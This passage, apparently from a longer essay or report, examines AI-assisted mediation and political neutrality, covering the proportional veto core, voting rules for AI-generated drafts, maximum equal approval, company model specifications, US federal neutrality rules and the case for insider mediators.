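The team also measured how much the minority influenced each statement. It converted the texts into numbers, placed them on a line between agreement and disagreement with the proposal, and calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions best matched the statement's position. The minority made up 29% of a group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which is close to population weighting. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36. However, people's own opinions more often moved towards the majority,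 which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

These results come from ordinary political disagreement. The minority was whoever disagreed with most of the group on one question, so unlike B and C in the town, a person could be in the minority on the voting age and in the majority on taxes fifteen minutes later. The team also vetted its questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, which would be hard to do in a dispute about a procession. It got similar results with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and sees no reason for the findings to depend on the country. But opinions on Brexit, where the team expected people to be more entrenched, did not move.

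### The majority vote inside the machine

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Schulze method is majoritarian. If six of ten participants come from A and all six rank the same draft first, that draft wins, however much the other four dislike it. The weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, so it doesn't rule out groups in which the minority had no influence. A mediator that claims to find common ground should be able to guarantee minorities some influence in every group.

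The majority can also win before anybody votes, because each finalist has already won a simulated majority vote. The system could discard a compromise that B and C would have liked without showing it to them.

This objection concerns the voting rule, which developers can replace. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the rule as adjustable, for example to amplify a minority's voice. Chooi and colleagues propose replacing or restricting the Schulze vote using the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

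### The proportional veto core

The proportional veto core consists of the options left when every coalition may rule out a share of the options matching its share of the people. Suppose there are n people and m drafts. A coalition of t people can rule out this many drafts:

v(t) = ⌈mt/n − 1⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A coalition blocks a draft if there are at least m − v(t) other drafts that all its members prefer to it. The core contains every draft that no coalition blocks. Subtracting 1 ensures that even the whole population can't rule out everything. With eleven drafts about the procession, the numbers are:

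| Coalition | Share of the town | Eleven times the share, minus 1 | Drafts it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5.6 | 6 |
| B | 30% | 2.3 | 3 |
| C | 10% | 0.1 | 1 |
| B and C together | 40% | 3.4 | 4 |
| Everyone | 100% | 10 | 10 |

A, B and C can rule out ten drafts between them, so at least one of the eleven remains. Suppose draft 1 keeps the old route with music and draft 11 cancels the procession. A ranks the drafts from 1 (best) to 11 (worst), and B ranks them in reverse. C likes draft 4 least because it sends the procession through C's streets. A rules out drafts 6 to 11, B rules out 1 to 3, and C rules out 4. That leaves draft 5, A's fifth choice and B's seventh. The Schulze method would have chosen draft 1, which B likes least.

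An absolute veto could leave the town with no draft that both communities accept. If A rejected everything below its fourth choice and B rejected everything below its sixth, A would accept only drafts 1 to 4 and B only drafts 6 to 11. Critics of constitutional vetoes worry about this kind of deadlock. The proportional veto avoids it by limiting how much each side can reject, but it doesn't guarantee that either community will like draft 5, so a joint statement would still need each community's approval.

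The council could find the surviving draft without any software. It would appoint six representatives from A, three from B and one from C, and each in turn would strike out their least favourite remaining draft. Moulin called this voting by veto, and he showed that the last draft is always in the core. In the example, the order of the turns makes no difference. But if C also liked draft 1 least and went first, C would strike out draft 1 and B could use its three vetoes on drafts 2, 3 and 4. B's representatives would then have a reason to wait for C to veto draft 1.

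*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) describes a version without turns. Every draft starts with the same capacity, and each person uses up the capacity of their least favourite draft at the same speed. When a draft's capacity runs out, the people using it up move on to their least favourite draft that still has capacity.

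The definition doesn't refer to communities. If some of A's members dislike the old route as much as B does, they are counted together with B's members, and nobody has to register as belonging to a community. Chooi and colleagues see this as an advantage over bridging-based ranking, which is based on approval across groups that the software has already identified.

### What the majority gives up

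Protecting minorities this way can make the outcome worse for the town as a whole. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study *k-ApprovalVeto*, a family of voting rules in which each person first approves their k favourite drafts and then casts k vetoes. Each veto goes to the person's least-liked remaining draft and cancels one of its approvals, or eliminates the draft if it has none left.

If k is 1 in the town, A's favourite draft starts with approvals from 60% of residents, and B and C have only enough vetoes to cancel 40%, so A's favourite wins. If k equals the number of drafts, every draft starts with the same number of approvals and the winner is in the proportional veto core. Values of k in between give partial protection. With k at 4, a group needs more than a quarter of the population to be sure of stopping its least favourite draft, so B is large enough but C isn't.

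Kizilkaya and Kempe measure how far the winning draft can fall short by treating people and drafts as points on a map of opinions, where everyone prefers the drafts closest to them. They add up the distances from all the people to the winning draft and compare the total with that of the best possible draft. With k at 1, the winner's total is never more than three times the best. With k at 4 the limit is nine times, and with eleven drafts and full veto power it is 21 times. These are worst cases, and an ordinary dispute may come nowhere near them, but they make it harder to claim that the veto core improves on majority voting without any drawback.

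### When the supply of drafts is unlimited

Moulin's definition requires a fixed list of drafts, but a language model can always write another one. Chooi and colleagues therefore replace the list with a pool, which is a fixed source of random drafts, such as one model with one prompt. A set's share of the pool is how often the source produces a draft from that set. A coalition with a share w of the population blocks a draft if the drafts that all its members prefer to it make up more than 1 − w + ε of the pool.

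The extra term, ε, is slack that makes blocking harder, with the same effect as subtracting ε from every coalition's share of the population. Without it, the core can be empty. For example, if everyone prefers draft 2 to draft 1, draft 3 to draft 2, and so on forever, then whichever draft the system picks, the whole town would rather have the next one. With any positive slack, there are always drafts that no coalition can block, and they make up at least ε of the pool. Any single draft can also be scored by the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it, with zero being the best score.

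Counting drafts by how often the model writes them helps protect a small group from rare but offensive texts. Suppose a model writes 99 harmless summaries for every one that insults C, and A's members slightly prefer the insulting one. The Schulze method would choose the insulting summary because it beats each harmless one by 60 to 40, however many harmless ones there are. Under the veto core, C can block a summary if it prefers a little over 90% of the pool to that summary. C prefers 99% of the pool to the insulting summary, so it can block it.

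To find a surviving draft, Chooi and colleagues use a sampling version of Moulin's voting by veto:

1. Draw a large number of drafts from the pool.
2. Choose a resident at random, ask which remaining draft they like least, and remove it.
3. Repeat with another random resident until one draft is left.

If the algorithm is to find a draft in the core with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs this many drafts:

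τ = (8/ε²) · ln[(32/(ε²δ)) · ln(32/(ε²δ))]

A country would need no more drafts than the town, because the number doesn't depend on population size. For a slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,800 drafts and almost as many questions. To answer the first question, someone would have to find the worst of 10,800 drafts. Comparing two drafts at a time would be easier for residents but would take about 58 million comparisons. A slack of 0.1 would also leave C, at exactly 10% of the town, unable to block anything. Halving the slack raises the number of drafts to about 48,000.

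Chooi and colleagues prove that no other method can greatly reduce these numbers in the hardest cases, because the number of drafts and the number of questions must both grow in line with 1/ε². Producing a suitable draft is much easier than identifying which draft it is. At a slack of 0.1, 30 random drafts have at least a 95% chance of including one from the core, and the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts would have at least an 81% chance.

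A developer could have a model predict the residents' answers, as the Habermas Machine does, so that the number of questions would hardly matter. But a wrong prediction could waste C's veto on a draft C doesn't mind. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who communicate most naturally in another language or in non-standard English.

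### Tests with simulated voters

In practice, far fewer drafts may be enough. Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six American policy topics, using simulated people with detailed descriptions based on the US census. For each test, a small GPT-5 model wrote 100 statements, each from the viewpoint of a different simulated person, and ranked all the statements as each person would. The researchers applied the voting rules to only 20 random people and 20 random statements, then checked the winner against all 100 people and 100 statements.

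The table shows the slack needed on the topic of abortion to keep the winning statement in the core, as a percentage of the population. Because there were only about 40 runs, the last column is close to the single worst result.

| Method | Average slack | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous vetoes | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Borda count | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Schulze | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 2.0% | 23.3% |
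| Random statement | 6.1% | 31.0% |
| Most first choices | 8.7% | 33.4% |

The five voting rules finished in the same order on all six topics and on real rankings, including some from the Habermas Machine study. On average the Schulze method did well, which fits Tessler and colleagues' finding that minorities usually had some influence. In the worst cases, however, a minority of about 14% could have ended up with a statement it was entitled to block, which supports the objection.

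The test was also fairly easy. The researchers told the model to look for common ground when it wrote each statement, so the pool probably contained few texts that anybody would hate. In the town example, draft 1 would need a slack of at least 21%, because B prefers ten of the eleven drafts to it. If communities submit their own demands as drafts, the Schulze method could do much worse than it did in this test.

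Chooi and colleagues also asked a GPT model to write new compromise statements. With a mixed population, its statements on abortion needed an average slack of 0.3% if it saw people's rankings or descriptions, and 1.0% if it saw only the topic. When all the simulated people were conservatives, statements written from the topic alone needed a slack of 28%, which was worse than picking an existing statement at random. Giving the model descriptions of the people reduced that to 11%, while statements chosen by simultaneous vetoes needed 0.1%. When all the people were progressives, statements written from the topic alone needed only 1.9%.

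The conservative group wasn't divided in the way the town is, and the model was only predicting what conservatives would think. But the result is a reason not to rely on a model's judgment of which compromises are reasonable. If a community's views are unusual in the model's training data, a veto lets that community correct the model.

### Whoever fills the pool sets the value of a veto

The main weakness of the proportional veto is that its power depends on which drafts are in the pool. Suppose every draft either keeps the old route or doesn't, A prefers all the drafts that keep it, and B and C prefer all the others. Nobody changes their mind, but the outcome depends on the share of drafts that keep the old route:

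- Below 30%, B can block all of them by itself.
- Between 30% and 40%, B can still block them if C joins in.
- Above 40%, A can block everything else, so the procession keeps the old route.

With eleven drafts, an official who sided with A could write eight versions of the old route with different numbers of stewards, and B could veto only three of them. An official who sided with B could include only three old-route drafts, and B would then eliminate the route altogether. Copies of a draft don't have this effect under the Schulze method. Chooi and colleagues reply that this protection applies only to drafts that everyone ranks next to each other, and that slightly different versions can still change the result.

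They acknowledge that the pool has to be broadly acceptable to the voters and suggest several ways to fill it. One is to use a base model, which hasn't yet had preference training, because such models seem more politically moderate. But a base model learns from what people have written, and A's members may have written most of the text about the town.

Another suggestion, which the researchers used in their tests, is to pick random people and write a draft from each one's perspective. In the town, this could restore majority rule. If each draft asked for what that person wanted most, 60% of the pool would keep the old route, and A could block everything else. Chooi and colleagues prove a similar general result. If the pool reflects how much people value each draft, a draft will be the only one left when it is the first choice of a clear majority and has more than half of the total value.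 They consider this a sensible property, and it may be where majorities change from one issue to the next, but a permanent majority would get whatever it agreed on.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that nothing in the Habermas Machine ensured a representative range of drafts, and that it only avoided suggesting exactly the same draft twice. They would like the drafts to reflect majority and minority opinions in proportion, which in the town could again mean a pool that is 60% A's.

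The council could instead take a third of the drafts from each community. If only A's drafts kept the old route, B and C could block them together, but B couldn't do it alone. That would give the groups equal weight again, which A objects to. With a proportional veto, a developer therefore still has to choose between population and equality when the pool is filled. The communities should at least agree on the make-up of the pool before they see any drafts, and the council should publish how many drafts take each position.

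### Statements with several points

Vetoing a whole draft is also a clumsy way to object to one sentence, since the surviving draft may contain the same sentence. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends the veto core to choosing several items from a list, with joint statements as a main example. They argue that the usual proportional representation, which gives each group some of the points it likes, suits joint statements badly because it could put contradictory points in the same text when opinion is polarised. Leaving out what a group strongly opposes may matter more in a text that everyone has to endorse.

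In one example from Aziz and colleagues, five points compete for two places, and more than half the voters rank two particular points above two others. That majority can insist that at least one of the two lower-ranked points be left out. Aziz and colleagues prove that a selection satisfying all such demands always exists. A mediator can find one by choosing a point from the ordinary veto core, removing it from the list, and repeating. Checking whether someone else's selection meets the standard is much harder, because probably no method stays fast as the lists and groups grow. A community auditing an AI mediator's statement would therefore find it easier to check the mediator's steps than the finished text.

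### What a very small group cannot stop

With m drafts, a group can block its least favourite only if it has more than 1/m of the population. In a town of 10,000 with eleven drafts, that means at least 910 people. C has 1,000 residents, so it loses its only veto if 91 of them disagree with the rest about which draft is worst, unless people from other communities make up the difference. With ten drafts, C couldn't block anything even if it were unanimous. Kizilkaya and Kempe note that no rule can promise more. If eleven groups of equal size each hated a different one of eleven drafts, protecting all of them would rule out every draft.

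More drafts don't help a small community much. Suppose 100 residents belong to a fourth community, D, which has one small shrine. With 101 drafts, D could block one. But if ten drafts send the procession through the shrine's courtyard, D would need its neighbours' help to block the other nine. In the sampling version, any slack of 0.01 or more would remove even D's one veto.

A larger minority can be in the same position. If 40% of the drafts closed B's place of worship, B, with 30% of the population, couldn't block them all, however strongly its members felt. The veto core uses only the order in which people rank the drafts, so closing a place of worship counts the same as changing the colour of the stewards' jackets. A proportional veto therefore can't replace an absolute veto on vital interests. The council should remove drafts that violate a community's basic rights before the vote, however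 small the community is, and use proportional vetoes to choose among the rest.

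## What neutrality could mean for an AI

Weights and vetoes help a council choose between drafts that people can vote on. But most contested questions put to an AI system come from one person who wants an answer straight away, and nobody else in the town sees the answer. Developers and governments usually want it to be neutral, which could mean at least five things: refusing to answer, giving each side equal space, giving each view space according to its support in reliable sources, showing every reasonable view, or writing the answer that all sides approve of equally.

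### One question, five neutral answers

Suppose a teenager in Northern Ireland asks an AI system who was to blame for the Troubles, the conflict that began in the late 1960s and largely ended with the 1998 agreement. Many nationalists would start with the fifty-one years in which unionists formed every government, and with the conduct of the police and the British army. Many unionists would start with the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and its decision to bomb and shoot people. Others blame armed groups on both sides.

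The system could refuse to answer. It would avoid saying anything biased, but the teenager would be left with whatever version they hear at home or at school. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" because it endorses the status quo. Refusals can also favour one side overall even if each one looks neutral, as when a system discusses killings by the IRA but not killings by soldiers.

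Changing the subject has similar problems. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, imagine a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies with only the current share, the user may take that fact as an endorsement. The start date of a history of Northern Ireland can also suggest a political position. A history that starts in 1969 leaves out most of the unionist governments, and one that starts in 1921 makes the violence look like a response to them.

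Equal space would mean one paragraph for nationalists and one of the same length for unionists. This is easy to check, but somebody has to decide that there are two sides, and people who blame both get no space. A model could also pick a strong argument for one side and a weak one for the other, or give a false claim as much space as a true one.

Giving each view space according to its support in reliable sources deals with the false claim. OpenAI's 2025 rules set a similar standard, attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". But acceptance and evidential support are different measures. Measuring acceptance means counting people, which brings back population weighting. Evidence can settle who planted a bomb, but historians could agree about every event and still disagree about how much blame a bad government deserves for the violence that follows.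 The sources may also favour one side, since for half a century unionist ministers ran the departments that produced Northern Ireland's official records.

Fisher and colleagues call the fourth option reasonable pluralism, a term from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. It is close to the Overton pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues described. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests deciding which positions to include by counting the people who hold them instead of judging the ideas. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population should have one. In the procession dispute, C makes up 10% of the town, so this rule guarantees C a place only if the answer covers at least ten positions, and few residents would read an answer that long to the end.

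The last meaning depends on readers' reactions rather than the contents of the text. A developer would show several answers about the Troubles to unionists and nationalists, then choose the one that both groups approve of equally and as highly as possible. An answer that gave the number of deaths and blamed nobody might get lukewarm approval from everyone. One that set out each side's best case might do better, or it might anger the relatives of people killed by the IRA or the army.

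### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue that nobody can fully achieve it because every way of handling a political topic involves taking some position. An answer halfway between two camps is moderate, and moderation is also a political position. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares.

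It would also be impossible to confirm that a system was neutral, because we would need to know either how its answers change people's politics or what its developers really intended. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that Rawls distinguished between neutral procedures, aims and effects, and thought that nobody could have all three. He gave up on neutral effects because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which views flourish.

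AI adds technical obstacles to neutrality. Models learn from text written by people with political views, and the people who rate the models' answers have political views too. A model's answers also vary at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give one user a biased answer.

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but some answers can still be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues agree, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it and judge each on whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair to all viewpoints and respectful of the user's control.

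| Approximation | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead | Clarity, user's control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model labels the bias in its answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same answer, whoever they are | User's control |
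| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their views | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer describes the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose from models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

*Embracing Contradiction* reports that Fisher and colleagues evaluated nine models on 7,314 political queries. Refusal scored 100% on safety but did poorly on usefulness. Even the safety score is debatable, since Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

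Reflective neutrality would be a particularly bad choice for a mediator, because residents of A and B would get different accounts of the same procession, each confirming what they already thought. Uniform neutrality gives up the least of the options in the table, and a mediator in a divided society should probably treat it as a minimum. If a user writes "Derry" instead of "Londonderry", the model shouldn't infer that the user is a nationalist and adjust its account of the Troubles. But uniform neutrality doesn't determine what the shared answer should contain, so a system that gave everyone the unionist version would still meet the standard.

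### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues try to fill that gap by asking what neutrality is for. Drawing on conflict research, they answer that it keeps people on all sides trusting the same source, although they note that mediators with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective too. They reject the idea that a neutral AI should leave everyone's opinions unchanged, because such a system would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

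Their definition, maximum equal approval, has two steps. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of answer y to question x. The first step discards every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other one does better with one side and no worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The second step picks the most balanced answer on the frontier:

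y* = argmin f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), over all y in P(x)

Here f measures the imbalance between the sides, for which Stray and colleagues use |s₁ − s₂|. Suppose answer A has 40% approval on both sides, and answer B has 70% on one side and 65% on the other. A has equal approval, but both sides prefer B, so the first step removes A. Without that step, a developer could achieve neutrality by giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

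In theory, there should be exactly one point on the frontier where approval is equal. A model can write endless small variations of a text, so it should be able to move gradually from answers that favour one side to answers that favour the other, passing a point of equal approval on the way. There can't be two such points, because both sides would prefer the one with higher approval.

In practice, a developer can test only a few answers, so following the rule may lose a lot of approval on one side to gain a little on the other. Lowest-group approval has the same drawback.

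Stray and colleagues list other ways to measure imbalance. One is lowest-group approval, which here is the lower of the two scores. They also allow approval to be proportional to each side's size, so a developer who adopts their framework still has to choose between equal weight and population weighting.

The choice of measure also affects how easily a community can manipulate the result. Suppose nationalists honestly rate three answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, while unionists rate them 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If the answer with the smallest gap between its two scores wins, the middle answer is chosen because its scores are equal. If nationalists halve all their ratings, their favourite wins instead, because its gap, between 0.45 and 0.3, is now the smallest. A community that distrusted AI and honestly marked every answer down would have the same effect. Ranking answers by the lower of their two scores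 would still select the middle answer here, so it is the safer measure, although a bigger exaggeration would defeat it too.

### The test on American politics

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 American disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and deportation. They used a standard survey question to define the two sides of each issue. They also collected ten questions per issue for the models to answer, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. These ranged from neutral to strongly favouring either side.

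Each question received eight types of response. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer. The balanced answer had one short paragraph for each side and ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table shows average approval among people on the more conservative and more liberal side of each issue, and how often each answer came closest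 to the ideal.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

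The balanced answer came closest on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's default answer was just as even, but it reached the frontier on only one issue, because some other answer nearly always did better with one side without doing worse with the other. The other four models' default answers were more popular with liberals on average, though not on every issue.

Stray and colleagues also compared how people rated a balanced answer with how they rated one that took their side. On average, approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower on both sides, and agreement that it was fair was at most 2% lower.

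This is encouraging, but the approval was mild. A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree", and the balanced answer averaged just under 0.7. Most of the answers it was compared with weren't designed to be balanced, so its success doesn't show that two short paragraphs are the best format. Approval was also lower when the question was politically charged, as many questions about a procession or the Troubles would be.

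The larger problem is that the test covered ordinary political disagreement. Participants often took the liberal side on one issue and the conservative side on another, and their opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual liberal-conservative divide. In a deeply divided society, where the sides rarely change, people might judge an answer by which side it seemed to help. All the participants were in the United States, and Stray and colleagues have not run the test on an ethnic or religious conflict.

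### Readers who don't want the other side included

The averages also hide some large drops in approval. The balanced answer on abortion lowered approval among conservatives by 26%, and the one on moving money from the police to social services lowered it among liberals by 14%. The balanced answers always gave each side a paragraph, so Stray and colleagues conclude that these readers disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

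This objection can be reasonable. If someone believes that abortion kills a child, a paragraph about the benefits of legal abortion treats the child's death as one consideration among several. Other participants found it dehumanising when a model applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem. People with strong views also tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. Better wording might reduce that impression, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the other side's view should not be included.

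Such readers were uncommon in the study. Only 4% of evaluations of balanced answers were very negative, compared with 14% for one-sided answers and 7% for default ones. But such readers could be much more common in a society where one community regards the other's procession as a desecration, or where readers have lost relatives to the people whose case the model is explaining. For a mediator there, the 26% loss on abortion may be a better guide than the average.

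Leaving out the other side would make things worse, though. Stray and colleagues argue that a view is no longer fringe once it has enough supporters to cause a recognisable controversy, and that a faction excluded from democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy. They accept some exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government require

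The companies' published rules combine several of the five meanings. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says Anthropic's Claude models should be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". This resembles equal approval, except that "rightly" implies people's approval could be mistaken. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited political opinions. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and try to present several perspectives when there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits. The document also acknowledges that the ethical ideals Claude is meant to follow are "not fully neutral".

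Anthropic has trained its models on related character traits since early 2024, including a reluctance to take strong partisan stances where reasonable people disagree. It has also tested how even-handed models are, and Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. All of these models are now old. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests because they consider only the American divide between liberals and conservatives and don't ask people to judge the answers. The council could therefore learn little from a high score about how A and B would receive an answer about the procession.

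OpenAI replaced its rules for model behaviour on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that objectivity is still the default. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what a user would like. A model that followed this rule wouldn't change its account of the Troubles because a user wrote "Derry" instead of "Londonderry". However, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new rules.

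OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required models to answer factual questions from the evidence and moral questions by presenting different perspectives without taking a stance. It made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asked whether genocide was justified or slavery should be legal, the model had to say clearly that these were wrong. OpenAI warned against "false neutrality" where there was no valid opposing view. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared this version with the updated one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 version is still a useful example of how such rules work.

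The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. President Trump set out two principles in an executive order in July 2025. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

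The White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) turned these principles into contract terms in December. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. Agencies can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a problem. The requirements don't apply to national security systems or to what companies sell to the public, and they expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them. Hickok (2026) criticises the policy for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

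Because it includes the word "intentionally", the second principle partly tests for neutral aims, which Fisher and colleagues consider impossible to verify. A model that leaned to one side by accident might satisfy the principle. OMB lets agencies ask for more objective evidence, such as results from pairs of politically opposed prompts. But the order's title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, names only one camp's ideology, which gives that camp a reason to doubt the government's definition of neutral. If A's councillors alone defined neutrality for the town's AI system, B and C would have the same doubt.

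### When balance favours one side

Critics can object to all these rules on the grounds that a balanced answer favours one side when the situation itself is unequal. If one community governs and the other has no power, treating their complaints as equivalent makes the existing arrangement look like a reasonable position in a debate. Stray and colleagues take this objection seriously and give three replies.

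The first reply is that the less powerful side is often a minority, and equal approval gives a minority more influence per person. That is true of B and C, but it doesn't help when a minority rules over a majority, as white South Africans did under apartheid. Equal approval would have given those rulers extra influence over the answer as well. The second reply is that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the stronger side to another source, so the two sides would no longer share any information. This is a good practical argument, but it gives a kind of veto to the side more willing to walk away.

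The third reply is that people disagree about which side has more power, so a system should start by treating both sides equally. It may well be unclear who has more power when one side has the larger army and the other has stronger allies. But some facts about power are easy to establish, such as who governed Northern Ireland before the Troubles. An answer about the Troubles should include both that fact and the IRA's killings of civilians, even if the first lowers approval among unionists and the second lowers it among nationalists.

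Documented atrocities are a harder case for equal approval. International courts have ruled that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, when they killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. Many Bosnian Serb politicians still deny that it was genocide. Suppose an answer that states the courts' finding gets 90% approval from Bosniaks and 15% from Serbs, while a vague answer that says only that many people suffered and that opinions differ gets 35% from Bosniaks and 40% from Serbs. Neither answer has higher approval from both groups, so both are on the frontier. The vague answer wins under the rule, whether the rule favors the smaller gap between the groups or the higher minimum score.

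The usual reply is that a model should state facts plainly and be neutral only about values. OpenAI's 2025 rules took this approach, the US government's two principles make a similar distinction, and Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values. On Srebrenica, a model would report the killings and the rulings as facts, then present different views about what Bosnia's constitution should look like today. This approach is effective against outright denial, and a mediator should adopt it.

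But the line between facts and values is least clear where a mediator needs it most. Stray and colleagues suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. If a community rejects an international court, telling its members that the court has settled the matter won't persuade them. People who argue about Srebrenica disagree about whether the killings were genocide, which depends partly on evidence and partly on a legal definition. Hardly any of them say that genocide is acceptable, so OpenAI's exception for genocide doesn't resolve this kind of dispute.

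A model can also mislead people using only true statements, for example by describing every bombing by the IRA and no shooting by soldiers, or the reverse. Deciding what to leave out requires a judgment about what matters. Askell and Carlsmith's test of whether a moral consensus exists has a similar weakness, because the answer depends on whom the model counts. A and B may each have a consensus about the procession but hold opposite views.

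Stray and colleagues hope that equal approval will itself encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They present this as a hypothesis for future work. It seems plausible when each side can spot the other's errors, but less so when one side believes something false, since its members will give the correction a low rating.

A developer could avoid the Srebrenica result by removing inaccurate and evasive answers first and comparing approval only among the rest. Before the vote, the council would likewise remove drafts that violate basic rights. The best remaining answer might still be much less popular with Serbs than with Bosniaks, and the developer would have to accept that. Somebody also has to decide which facts are well established, so the developer should publish its sources and let each community challenge them with evidence.

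For the procession, the system could first give every user the same statement of what is on record, such as the age of the route, any court rulings and any past injuries. It could then explain the reasons of A, B and C at about equal length, and the council could ask readers from each community whether the system described their own case fairly. If B's readers complain that the history starts too late, the system should add the earlier events, provided they happened. It should keep an accurate sentence about injuries even if A's readers object to it.

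## Whether a mediator should be an outsider

Even an accurate, balanced account of the procession won't help if B's residents distrust whoever wrote it. Research on human mediators gives several reasons to doubt that a council should always choose an outsider with no connection to the town. Those reasons may also apply to an AI system, which can seem like the ideal outsider.

### Having ties and taking sides

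People call a mediator neutral for having no ties to the parties or for favouring none of them, but a mediator can have one of these properties without the other. A retired teacher from B who taught children from all three communities has ties to nearly everyone and may still treat them fairly. A consultant from abroad who thinks religion should stay indoors has no ties to anyone but would favour banning the procession. In *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, Zartman (2008) uses "source bias" for a mediator's past ties and "content bias" for how the mediator behaves now.

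According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *The Inside Story* (2017), communities in many conflicts prefer insiders as mediators, who know the situation, already have people's trust and will stay, even though people assumed that neutral outsiders were best.

### The pastors in Nicaragua

Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, distinguish outsider-neutral mediators, who are trusted because they have no connection to the dispute, from insider-partial mediators, who are trusted because of personal connections that exist before the talks and continue after them. They link the insider's kind of trust to *confianza*, a Spanish word for trust built through a relationship.

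Their main example is the conflict between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and the indigenous peoples of its Caribbean coast, chiefly the Miskito. *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* (Mehuron, 1991) describes what happened. The coast was mostly Protestant, while the rest of the country was mostly Catholic and Spanish-speaking. Fighting broke out in 1981. The government moved nearly 20,000 people away from the Honduran border, and another 30,000 fled into Honduras.

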